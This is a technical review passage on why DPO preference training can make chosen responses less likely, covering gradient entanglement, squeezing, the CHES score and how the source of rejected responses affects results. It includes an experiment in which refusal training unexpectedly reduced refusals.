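These measurements confirm that DPO can concentrate a large model's predictions, but Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the chosen responses became less likely. In a separate experiment, they found that SFT can concentrate predictions too. After ordinary SFT on about 85,000 captioning examples, the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of how spread out they are) had dropped sharply. They also call this squeezing, although SFT has no explicit negative gradient. Ren and Sutherland likewise saw the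 top tokens gain probability during SFT, but more slowly than during DPO.

### Separating the two halves of the loss

A log-probability curve from a DPO run shows only the combined effect of both halves of the gradient. If the positive half alone would raise a response's log-probability by 10 nats and the negative half would lower it by 15, the curve falls by 5. It would fall by the same amount if the two effects were +1 and −6. In the first case, the push towards y+ works well but the negative half outweighs it, while in the second, the push towards y+ has little effect. The two cases may call for different remedies.

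Comparing DPO with SFT doesn't fully solve this problem. SFT has no negative half, but it also lacks β and the DPO weight, so it pushes towards y+ with a different strength. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the effect of each half separately at checkpoints during training.

Another way to test this is to change one half of the gradient and measure the effect. Ren and Sutherland made y− more likely before DPO by finetuning on both responses, and probabilities then fell more slowly during DPO. Zhang and colleagues added a factor to the loss that weakens only the rejected half when y− is already unlikely. With this factor, the total variation distance was about 0.15 instead of 0.45, and the top token had 50–60% of the probability.

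It is unclear how much of that improvement comes from the loss. Zhang and colleagues write that both models started from the same smoothed SFT stage, but one of their tables lists plain DPO with an ordinary SFT stage. Focal-DPO is a better comparison. It weakens both halves together by reducing the weight of easy pairs. It started from the smoothed model and ended at a distance of 0.28, almost twice as far. This suggests that the rejected half causes much of the shift, although the two methods may also differ in how much they weaken training overall.

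## Why does the chosen response often become less likely too?

Both halves of the DPO gradient change the same parameters, so the push against the rejected response y− also affects the probability of the chosen response y+. This effect can outweigh the direct push towards y+. Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preference loss falls but the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower after training than before. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report the problem. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout.

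### The condition for a single pair

Write g+ for the gradient of log π(y+ | x) and g− for the gradient of log π(y− | x). With learning rate η and DPO weight w, a DPO step on this pair changes the parameters by ηβw(g+ − g−). For a small step, the change in a log-probability is the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. This gives

change in log π(y+ | x) ≈ ηβw ( ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩ )

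change in log π(y− | x) ≈ ηβw ( ⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g−‖² )

In the first line, ‖g+‖² is the effect of the push towards y+. It is never negative, which is why a small SFT step on y+ can't make y+ less likely. DPO subtracts the inner product ⟨g+, g−⟩, which measures how far the push against y− also lowers y+. The chosen response therefore becomes less likely if

⟨g+, g−⟩ > ‖g+‖²

Subtracting the second change from the first shows that the gap between the two log-probabilities grows by ηβw‖g+ − g−‖², which is never negative. The loss therefore falls even if y+ becomes less likely.

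*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, derives this condition and calls the coupling "gradient entanglement". The table shows how the outcome depends on the lengths of the two gradients and the cosine of the angle between them. Changes are in units of ηβw.

| ‖g+‖ | ‖g−‖ | Cosine | Change in log π(y+) | Change in log π(y−) | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
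| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.6 | −3.6 | +4.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 | +2.6 |

Dividing both sides of the condition by the product of the gradient lengths gives cosine > ‖g+‖/‖g−‖. A cosine can't exceed one, so y+ can become less likely only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues found that it often does, which is consistent with unlikely tokens having larger residuals. If the chosen response has the longer gradient, the rejected response may become more likely instead, as in the last row. That would be a serious failure if training was meant to suppress y−.

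At any point in training, β, the reference model and the DPO weight only scale these changes, so they don't affect whether a small step makes y+ more or less likely.

### Tests on summaries and sentiment labels

Yuan and colleagues trained two models on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries both rose overall for Mistral 7B and both fell overall for Llama-3 8B. In each model, the two log-probabilities moved up and down together from step to step, as one would expect if their gradients were strongly aligned.

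They tested the mechanism more directly with GPT-2 small on short messages labelled as positive or negative. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected one gave the opposite. Only the wording around the label differed between datasets.

| Chosen response | What happened to its log-probability |
|---|---|
| "Positive." | Rose |
| "Positive sentiment." | Fell |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Fell further |

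The cosine between the two gradients became negative for the single-word labels. It was positive for the longer responses and increased with the number of words after the label. For individual tokens, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

But the measured gradients didn't satisfy the condition for a fall in either of the datasets where y+ fell. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the first-order approximation may be too loose. Another possible reason is that the condition describes a step on only one pair. In these datasets, the chosen response to a positive message is the rejected response to a negative one, so steps on other pairs push directly against that response. The experiment supports a link between gradient similarity and falling probability, but not the exact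 threshold.

### Shared words after the first difference

Pal and colleagues (2024) had already argued that DPO can lower the probability of y+ when the two responses are nearly identical. Yuan and colleagues restate the argument position by position, for two responses that differ in one token in the middle.

The shared beginning keeps its probability because the two pushes on it cancel. At the token that differs, the log-probability of the chosen token rises by 1 − p(chosen) + p(rejected), in units of the step. (The theorem in the main text swaps the two probabilities, but the proof in the appendix has them right.) The chosen response loses probability on the shared tokens after the difference.

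Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.7 after "Negative", with a single alternative token in both contexts. DPO pushes "sentiment" up after "Positive" with a strength of only 0.1, because the token is already likely there, and down after "Negative" with a strength of 0.3. If the contexts are so similar that both pushes act on the same logits, the logit of "sentiment" falls by 0.2 and that of the alternative rises by 0.2. The log-probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" then falls by 0.04.

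If "Positive" and "Negative" had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the chosen label would gain 0.8. An ending of twenty shared tokens like "sentiment" would cancel that gain, and a longer ending would make the whole chosen response less likely.

The argument holds only if the model is more confident of the shared words after the chosen token than after the rejected one, which Pal and colleagues assume. It also treats the logits at different positions as separate parameters, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size. It doesn't explain why y+ falls when the responses have little text in common.

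### Why even a single token can lose probability

The shared-ending argument can't apply if each response is one token. If the feature vector h for the prompt is also fixed, y+ can't lose probability at all. Razin and colleagues prove that its log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − p(y+) + p(y−)) · ‖h‖²

which is never negative. In a real network, however, training also changes the feature vector, by moving it in the direction of the vector of y+ minus the vector of y−.

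In this example, the last-layer vectors for "No" and "Never" are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), as before, but the vector for "Yes" is (1, 3). With the feature vector (−0.5, 0.5), the logits for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 1, 0 and 1. The table shows, in units of ηβw, the effect of a small DPO step with "No" chosen and "Never" rejected.

| Token | Probability | Logit change from the feature vector | Logit change from the last layer | Change in log-probability |
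|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.42 | +2 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.16 | −2 | −0.5 | −5.7 |
| Yes | 0.42 | +6 | 0 | +2.8 |

The logit of "No" rises by 2.5, but the average logit, weighted by probability, rises by 3.2. "No" therefore becomes less likely, even though it becomes more likely relative to "Never". Most of the probability that the two responses lose goes to "Yes", which has the opposite meaning and doesn't appear in the pair.

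According to the general theorem, y+ can become less likely for two reasons. First, the vectors of y+ and y− may have a large inner product, so that subtracting the vector of y− from that of y+ removes much of what makes y+ likely. Second, other probable tokens may have vectors that point in the direction of the difference. Razin and colleagues split this difference into a part along the vector of y+ and a part at right angles to it. In the three models they studied, the part at right angles was larger, so unrelated tokens can gain substantial probability.

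Their analysis treats each context's feature vector as a freely adjustable parameter. A real network computes all these vectors from shared weights, so the theorem leaves out some ways one context can affect another.

### Training on one prompt

To test whether displacement requires long responses or many examples, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompts asked whether a model would make a given statement. After one epoch of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they picked one at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on it with β = 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts per setting and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

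The third column of the table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps. The last column shows the main gains in probability between the start of DPO and step 100. The symbol ␣ marks a leading space, and a word with a leading space is a different token from the same word without one.

| Model | Preference | Largest drop in y+ | Main gains by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
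| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | ␣Yes +0.60, Yes +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | ␣No +0.44, ␣no +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes +0.71, ␣Yes +0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | ␣yes +0.69, yes +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure +0.86 |

The rise of "Yes" mentioned earlier occurred in OLMo-1B when it was trained to prefer "No" over "Never". By step 5, the probability of "Yes" had increased by 0.40 on average, but this was temporary. By step 25, the probability of "no" with a leading space had increased by 0.90, and at step 100 nearly all the gains in probability were for variants of "no".

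The drops also don't compare the start of training with the end. In four of the six settings, the chosen token became more likely early in training and then lost only part of that gain, so on average it was still more likely at step 100 than before DPO. Those four settings don't show likelihood displacement if it is defined as a fall in likelihood from before training to after.

The experiment shows that the chosen token can lose a lot of probability even when responses are short and the dataset is small. Its probability still dropped in every setting, by between 0.10 and 0.99, when Razin and colleagues left out the earlier SFT stage.

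### The CHES score for whole responses

For longer responses, the feature vectors also matter. The last layer's share of the inner product ⟨g+, g−⟩ is a sum over all pairs of positions, one in each response. Each term is the inner product of the two residuals times the inner product of the two feature vectors. The last layer's share of ‖g+‖² has the same form, but with both positions in y+.

Razin and colleagues found that on average over 69% of the residual products were positive. They replaced all of them with 1, which leaves only the feature vectors. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

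CHES(y+, y−) = ⟨ H(y+), H(y−) ⟩ − ‖ H(y+) ‖²

H(y) is the sum of the feature vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of y. The score is a rough version of the condition ⟨g+, g−⟩ > ‖g+‖², and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of y+. Computing it takes much less compute than comparing gradients, since it needs only one forward pass over the data.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and took a subset of 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on each subset for one epoch. For all three models, the chosen responses' average log-probability rose in the lowest-scoring subset and fell more as the subsets' scores increased. The pattern was similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO in place of DPO.

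Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to the problem, was not a useful predictor, and neither was the inner product of the two responses' final feature vectors. When the researchers ranked pairs by either measure, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset. A small edit distance can make the chosen response less likely in controlled cases, but it doesn't identify the pairs that cause this in an ordinary dataset.

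A high CHES score doesn't necessarily mean that two responses are similar in meaning, because the score also depends on length. Suppose that every feature vector is the same and has length 1. If y+ has 10 tokens and y− has 20, the score is 200 − 100 = 100. With the lengths reversed, it is 200 − 400 = −200. Razin and colleagues found that in high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The comparison with edit distance therefore doesn't show how much of the score's success comes from length alone. For filtering data, they divide the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the squared length of y+, which makes both scores in the example zero.

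### Training a model to refuse can make it refuse less

The most worrying evidence comes from a safety training experiment. Razin and colleagues trained on 85% of 435 unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label.

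Both models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO then made the models refuse less often on the prompts they had trained on:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. Unlike the single-prompt results, these rates come from text that the finished models wrote. The chosen responses had also become less likely, and the models now complied with some requests for which they had previously written two refusals. The obvious explanation is that lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the others, including the chosen one.

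Filtering the data prevented the decline. The researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate more than DPO on all the pairs with an SFT term added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more.

The filtered run also involved much less training. The full set has about 370 pairs, which at a batch size of 32 gives about 12 updates per epoch. Five percent of the set is about 18 pairs, which fit in a single batch. Less training could explain why the refusal rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. A run on 18 random pairs would help separate the effect of filtering from the effect of less training.

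Two further runs support the explanation based on similarity. In one, the researchers trained on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, both written by various other models and labelled by people. The chosen responses became more likely, and refusals did not decline. In the other, they trained only on pairs of two refusals, and the refusal rate dropped as it had with the full dataset. It also dropped when they trained on pairs of two harmful answers, but that is less surprising because those pairs explicitly reward one harmful answer over another.

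The score mostly flagged pairs whose two responses had the same label. A developer who has such labels might get much of the benefit by dropping pairs with matching labels. CHES would be more useful for data where nobody has sorted responses into types.

### Other pairs can lower the chosen response

A training set contains thousands of pairs, and training on one pair can change how likely the chosen responses in the others are. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares one gradient step on a single pair with one step on many pairs. The step on a single pair made y+ and a response similar in meaning to it more likely, and made y− less likely. The step on many pairs made many of the chosen responses less likely, which Kim and colleagues attribute to correlations in meaning between responses.

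Razin and colleagues explain this more exactly for single-token responses. Suppose another prompt has a similar feature vector and its pair doesn't include y+. Training on that pair lowers the probability of y+ after the original prompt if the model gives the pair's chosen token a higher probability there than its rejected one. For example, suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.20 and C a probability of 0.08 after the original prompt. Training on the other prompt with B chosen and C rejected also raises B and lowers C after the original prompt. B gains more probability than C loses, and the difference comes from the remaining tokens, including y+.

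The two preferences don't have to conflict. If one prompt's chosen token, y+, is the other's rejected token, the second preference directly lowers the probability of y+. A larger dataset can therefore make displacement worse, although a single pair is enough to cause it.

### How far does the squeezing effect explain this?

Ren and Sutherland attribute the fall in the probability of y+ to the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely token moves probability to the most likely one. Razin and colleagues object that squeezing "does not fully capture why likelihood displacement occurs". Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for a fixed feature vector and single-token responses, but in that setting the push towards y+ always outweighs the squeezing. Ren and Sutherland, however, write that the conclusions of Razin and colleagues "align with ours well".

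The objection is correct, but only for a pair of single tokens. With longer responses, squeezing can make y+ less likely even if the features are fixed. Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 in every context, and all contexts have the same feature vector of length 1. If the chosen response is B and the rejected response is D, a DPO step changes the log-probability of B by +0.82, in units of ηβw. If the rejected response is instead D four times in a row, the change is −0.13, because the one push towards B doesn't offset the four pushes against D, which squeeze probability towards A. The log-probability of A rises by 0.37, although A is in neither response.

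This example also agrees with the CHES result, since the rejected response is the longer one. The two accounts are best seen as parts of the same calculation, because both depend on how strongly an update on y− carries over to y+. Squeezing describes the part due to the softmax and the current probabilities, and the analysis of token vectors adds the part due to changes in the features.

The squeezing account predicts that tokens that were already likely will gain probability, whereas the other account predicts gains for tokens whose vectors align with the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. The second account more easily explains the early rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B. Neither reliably predicts which whole responses will gain. Razin and colleagues say this is difficult to describe in general, so they chose refusals, where a judge can easily sort the results.

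### When is a fall in the chosen response acceptable?

If y+ and y− both lose probability, other responses must gain it. Cho and colleagues describe this as a shift towards responses outside the training distribution, but such responses aren't necessarily bad. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as y+, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, a shift from "No" to "no" is benign because the meaning stays the same, while a shift from refusing a request to giving harmful instructions is catastrophic. The log-probability of y+ falls in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

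They also suggest that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, because few answers are correct. That seems too strong, since a problem with one correct result may have many correct written solutions. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, the 13B Baichuan2 model improved at mathematics while its chosen solutions became slightly less likely.

The chosen response can even have a lower probability at the optimum of the training objective than it had initially. The preference data show only that y+ is better than y−, and both may be mediocre. In the earlier example with three responses, the middle one has a higher reward than the first, so it would usually be y+ when the two are compared. But with β = 0.5, its optimal probability is about 0.27, below its initial 0.3, because the third response is better still.

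Kim and colleagues describe how DPO could learn this from data. If updates on one response didn't affect any other, a step would raise a response's probability only if that response won more of its comparisons than the model's implicit rewards predict. At the start of training, these rewards predict a 50% chance of winning every comparison. A response that is y+ in 40% of its comparisons should therefore become less likely.

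This justification rarely fits ordinary preference datasets, where a chosen response typically appears in just one pair. The response won its only comparison, so nothing in the data justifies lowering its probability. When its probability falls anyway, it is because training on other text changed the shared parameters, and the result may be good or bad.

How much a fall in the probability of y+ matters depends on where y+ came from. Yuan and colleagues argue that the probability should rise, or at least not fall, if y+ is a human demonstration in mathematics or coding, or an answer from a stronger model that the developer wants to imitate. If both responses are samples from a model still in training, it is less clear whether the probability of either should rise or fall. In that case, a developer learns more by sampling new responses from the trained model and judging their quality than by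 tracking the probability of y+.

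## Does it matter who wrote the rejected response?

The DPO gradient has no term for who wrote the responses, but changing the source of y− changes the residuals, the contexts and the similarity between y− and y+. Ren and Sutherland expect trouble when y− comes from another model or a person, because such text often contains tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability, and pushing those tokens down further also takes probability away from other tokens. A response sampled from the model itself consists mostly of likely tokens, so it should be safer to push down.

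*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, shows how large the difference in likelihood can be. After SFT, a 72-billion-parameter model gave the tokens of its own wrong answers to coding problems a geometric mean probability of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the tokens of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. The small model's answers were also about twice as long, so their total log-probability was roughly −190, compared with −20 for the large model's own answers.

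### How the source's distribution sets the update

The effect of the source has a simple formula for single tokens after one context. A negative step of size s raises every logit k by s · p(k) and also lowers the rejected token's logit by s. If the source writes token k with frequency q(k), the average change is

average change in logit k = s · ( p(k) − q(k) )

The negative half of the gradient therefore moves the model away from whatever the source writes more often than the model does. The table shows this for the earlier example, using a step size of 1. In that example, the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02.

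| Source of rejected tokens | Frequencies of A, B, C, D | Average logit changes | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70 |
| A more varied writer | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | +0.30, −0.10, −0.12, −0.08 | 0.78 |
| A writer who always picks D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +0.70, +0.20, +0.08, −0.98 | 0.81 |

In the first row, the model often samples A, and each push against A spreads probability over the other tokens. On average, the squeezing from the rare samples of D exactly offsets this spreading. Cai and colleagues note that the same cancellation holds for whole responses in a real network, because the average of ∇log π(y | x) over responses sampled from π is zero.

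The same fact has a useful consequence for preference pairs. If both responses are independent samples from the model, the gradients of winners and losers must average to zero together, so

average of g− = −(average of g+)

At the start of training, every pair has a DPO weight of 0.5, so pushing down the losers has, on average, the same effect as pushing up the winners. Suppose a judge prefers token B to every other token. B makes up 20% of the samples, but 36% of the winners and 4% of the losers. Both pushes raise B's logit in proportion to 0.16, the difference between B's share of the samples and its share of the winners or losers.

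These results describe the average over many samples at the first step. A typical dataset has only one pair per prompt, so there is little to average over. The model also soon differs from the one that wrote the responses, and once p departs from q, each further negative step tends to widen the difference, as explained earlier.

### Making the rejected response likely before DPO

Ren and Sutherland tested their explanation by changing the model rather than the data. They ran SFT for two epochs on both y+ and y−, instead of y+ alone, then ran ordinary DPO on the same pairs. Ren describes this as making the rejected responses more "on-policy", although the model still didn't write them. The table shows how often judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained in the standard way.

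| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO, as expected from training it to imitate the worse answers, but better after DPO. During DPO, probabilities fell more slowly, as mentioned earlier, and the most likely tokens gained less probability, as the squeezing account predicts.

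Both models went through the same DPO stage, so the difference must come from the SFT stage. It may not come from the probability of y− specifically, because SFT on both responses also gives the model twice as many texts per epoch and a wider range of answers to each prompt. A control with a second good answer in place of y− would test whether the rejected response itself matters. The win rates are also relative, so they don't separate improvement in the new model from deterioration in the standard one. After two epochs, the two judges' estimates of the benefit differ by 13 points.

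### Fresh samples during training: the 2024 experiments

Sampling new responses from the model is a more direct way to keep y− likely. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues varied on-policy sampling and the negative gradient separately. To vary the sampling, they made methods such as PPO draw either small batches, so that updates used fresh text, or large batches, where much of the text was stale by the time training reached it. To study the negative gradient, they used fixed data to compare DPO and IPO with methods that only raise probabilities.

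The benefits depended on which responses earned high rewards. In one synthetic task, shorter responses earned higher rewards, and the best were much shorter than the model's usual ones. Fresh samples and a negative gradient each helped, and DPO on fresh samples, which combines the two, did best. In another task, the ideal length was the dataset's average of 203, and all methods performed about equally well. On AlpacaFarm, a more realistic preference task, fresh samples also gave higher rewards, but that test used two methods other than DPO.

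Tajwar and colleagues also found a result that is hard to reconcile with any simple link between off-policy data and a fall in the probability of y+. The table shows how DPO changed the probabilities of the two responses.

| Model | Authors of the pairs | y+ | y− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | The reference model | Fell | Fell |
| Mistral-7B | Other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Rose | Fell |

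The chosen response became less likely when the pairs were on-policy at the start of training and more likely when they were not. The paper attributes this to the larger network and the larger differences in meaning between responses from different models. Since the models and datasets both differed, the comparison can't separate these causes, but it shows that off-policy pairs don't always make the chosen response less likely.

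In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo, Zhang and colleagues used fresh samples with DPO and similar losses. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes their method as a form of online DPO in which a second language model, rather than a reward model, picks the better of two responses. Guo and colleagues found that it outperformed both offline training and RLHF in human evaluations on several tasks.

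*BPO* (2024) reports that adding even one round of data collection helped, though the total amount of preference data stayed the same. On TL;DR, the win rate against human-written text rose from 72.0% to 80.2%. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it was 82.2% with offline training and 89.1% with BPO. But BPO also keeps the trained model close to the one that wrote the samples, so the new data may not account for all of the gain.

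### Why did online training win?

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tried to find the cause. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training, mostly on a model with 770 million parameters, and compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Online training did better on all four datasets. It had no additional human preferences to learn from, because its preference labels came from a model trained on the same pairs that the offline runs used directly.

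Their SFT stage used both responses of every pair, as Ren and Sutherland's remedy did. Online training still had a clear advantage, so SFT on both responses doesn't replace fresh samples.

Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order necessarily reproduced the online run. After a complete shuffle, the pairs were hardly better than the ordinary offline data, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations. A light shuffle did little harm. Shuffling doesn't change the responses or labels, so the benefit depends on whether the current model is still likely to write a response when training uses it.

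When they replaced IPO with SFT on the better response of each pair, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as fresh ones, at least over the range of KL divergence that these runs covered. SFT only raises probabilities, whereas IPO, which did worse on the shuffled pairs, also lowers them. This is some of the best evidence that the source of the data matters because of the push against rejected responses.

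They also varied who wrote the responses in fixed datasets. High-quality pairs written entirely by the final online model improved the SFT model only slightly. Pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from a model after 800 steps of online training were more useful than pairs from the 800-step and 4,000-step models. The SFT model presumably wrote most of the rejected responses in the more useful pairs, since it was the weaker model. This fits the idea that y− should be likely under the model at the start of training.

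The probability of the chosen responses in the original dataset fell in every run, online and offline, and most in the offline runs. The fall in the online runs is less worrying than it sounds, because the model never trained on those responses in these runs and moved towards better ones of its own.

### Does the quality of the samples matter more?

The 2025 sampling study by Kim and colleagues gives another reason to sample from the model, which is to cover more responses. They prove that the DPO loss only loosely constrains the probabilities of responses outside the dataset. If a model minimises the loss, it will still do so after the probabilities of all the responses covered by the data are multiplied by the same factor below one and the remaining probability is distributed over the other responses in any way. New samples constrain some of the responses that the old data left free.

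They then analyse a toy model in which each response is a number and the reward falls with its squared distance from a target. If the samples cover every possible number and each round reaches its optimum, repeated rounds of DPO converge to the target. Drawing several responses and using the best as one response in the pair raises an upper bound on the size of the gradient. Learning may therefore be faster, though a higher bound doesn't guarantee a larger gradient. Near the target, this method also gives the loss less curvature than ordinary sampling does.

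To test the idea on a language model, Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback in three ways:

- with the original pairs
- with the chosen responses replaced by the best of several samples from the reference model, as scored by a reward model
- with a second round on top of this, using new chosen responses sampled from the improved model

The second model won 52.7% of comparisons with the first, and the third won 52.1% against the second and 58.6% against the first. These gains are modest, and the third model also had more training. Only the chosen responses changed, so the experiment is better evidence about the quality of y+ than about who should write y−. According to Cai and colleagues, an earlier study, *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen response often matters more than the contrast within a pair or the share of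 on-policy data.

### Rejected responses from smaller models

Cai and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of sources for rejected responses. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first by SFT on 75,752 verified GPT-4o solutions and then by DPO on 24,248 other problems. Every chosen response was a verified GPT-4o solution, and every rejected response failed at least one unit test. For each model size, they kept the prompts, chosen responses, starting point and training settings fixed, and varied only the model that wrote the rejected responses.

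The table shows the average percentage of correct programs on 5,000 new problems, with four sampled answers per problem. "Own y−" means that the SFT model wrote the rejected responses, which makes them on-policy at the start of DPO. "Original model" means the model of the same size before SFT.

| Trained model | After SFT | More SFT on y+ | DPO, own y− | DPO, y− from original model | DPO, y− from best smaller model |
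|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

On-policy rejected responses gave the worst DPO results at every model size, and they left the two smaller models worse than before DPO. All 18 combinations with a smaller Qwen source beat both same-size sources, so the advantage of smaller models doesn't depend on picking the best one afterwards. As the researchers replaced more of the original 14B model's rejected responses with those of a 1B Llama model, the score rose steadily from 59.7% to 63.3%. Results on mathematics mostly favoured smaller sources too.

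The gap is smaller if the model always picks its most probable next token. By this measure, the 72B model scored 68.0% with its own rejected responses and between 68.1% and 68.6% with those of smaller models. The 7B model scored 58.6% with its own, almost the same as before DPO (58.8%), even though its score on sampled answers dropped by three points. So training on its own mistakes mainly made its less probable answers worse. A possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that lowering the probability of likely tokens spreads probability over alternatives, while training against rejected responses from a more varied source concentrates it, which helps to some extent if the top answer is usually right.

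Cai and colleagues explain their results with a linear approximation of DPO around its starting point. Each response has a fixed list of features, namely the gradient of its log-probability. The average first update is

(β/2) · ( average features of y+ − average features of y− )

The chosen responses are the same in every run, so two sources can differ at this step only in the average features of their rejected responses. A source is useful if this difference moves the model in the direction that most improves task performance.

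A near miss can be less useful as a rejected response. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number, and another returns the largest number but returns zero if every number is negative. Suppose also that one feature separates "largest" from "smallest" and another marks the false lower limit of zero. Rejecting the first program teaches the model to choose the largest number. Rejecting the second teaches it only to drop the limit, because the correct program shares the "largest" feature, which therefore cancels. Which program is more useful to reject depends on which mistake the model makes.

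The approximation guarantees an improvement only when the total amount of training is small enough, and researchers can't observe the quantities that determine whether a source is useful. It therefore motivates experiments but can't predict which source will work best. In one set of experiments, Cai and colleagues changed the content of y− while keeping y+ fixed.

| Rejected responses | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
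|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish of the same length | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Code tokens in random order | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Real wrong answers, but to other problems | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Real wrong answers to the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

With gibberish as the rejected response, DPO did about as well as further SFT on y+ for the three larger models and slightly better for the smallest. DPO lowered the probability of gibberish more than that of any real response, without visible harm. The model never writes such text, so squeezing in those contexts has little effect on its answers. Using wrong answers to other problems as rejected responses recovered much of the benefit, which suggests that DPO partly moves the model away from general habits of weak programs, not just from particular mistakes.

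In another experiment, the researchers compared more likely and less likely rejected responses from the same source. Each source wrote eight candidates per problem, and the researchers matched the selected ones for length and share of tests passed. The less likely responses gave better results for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. If low probability were the main danger, one would expect them to give worse results.

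Likelihood still explains only a small part of the difference between sources. When the researchers chose the original 14B model's less likely responses, these had an average log-probability per token of −0.363, the same as randomly chosen responses from the 3B model. The 14B model scored 59.9% when trained with the 14B responses and 62.9% when trained with the 3B responses. Some other property of the smaller model's mistakes must account for the three-point difference.

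### On-policy pairs can still cause displacement

On-policy data did not cure DPO's problems in the 14B experiments. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 6.8 nats when the model's own mistakes were the rejected responses, and by 6.7 to 10.9 nats with the other sources. The largest falls didn't produce the worst models. With rejected responses from the 3B model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 10.2 nats, but performance was the best among the Qwen sources.

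The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues is a stronger counterexample because the failure appeared in the models' outputs. DPO made the models refuse unsafe requests less often, even though they had written their own training pairs. Training on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer from other models did not cause this decline.

Sampling responses from the model makes very unlikely tokens rarer in y−, which limits squeezing. But two samples from the same model are often alike, as in the many pairs where both responses are refusals, so lowering the probability of y− is more likely to lower that of y+ too. The average over many samples would favour refusals, but the dataset had only one pair per prompt.

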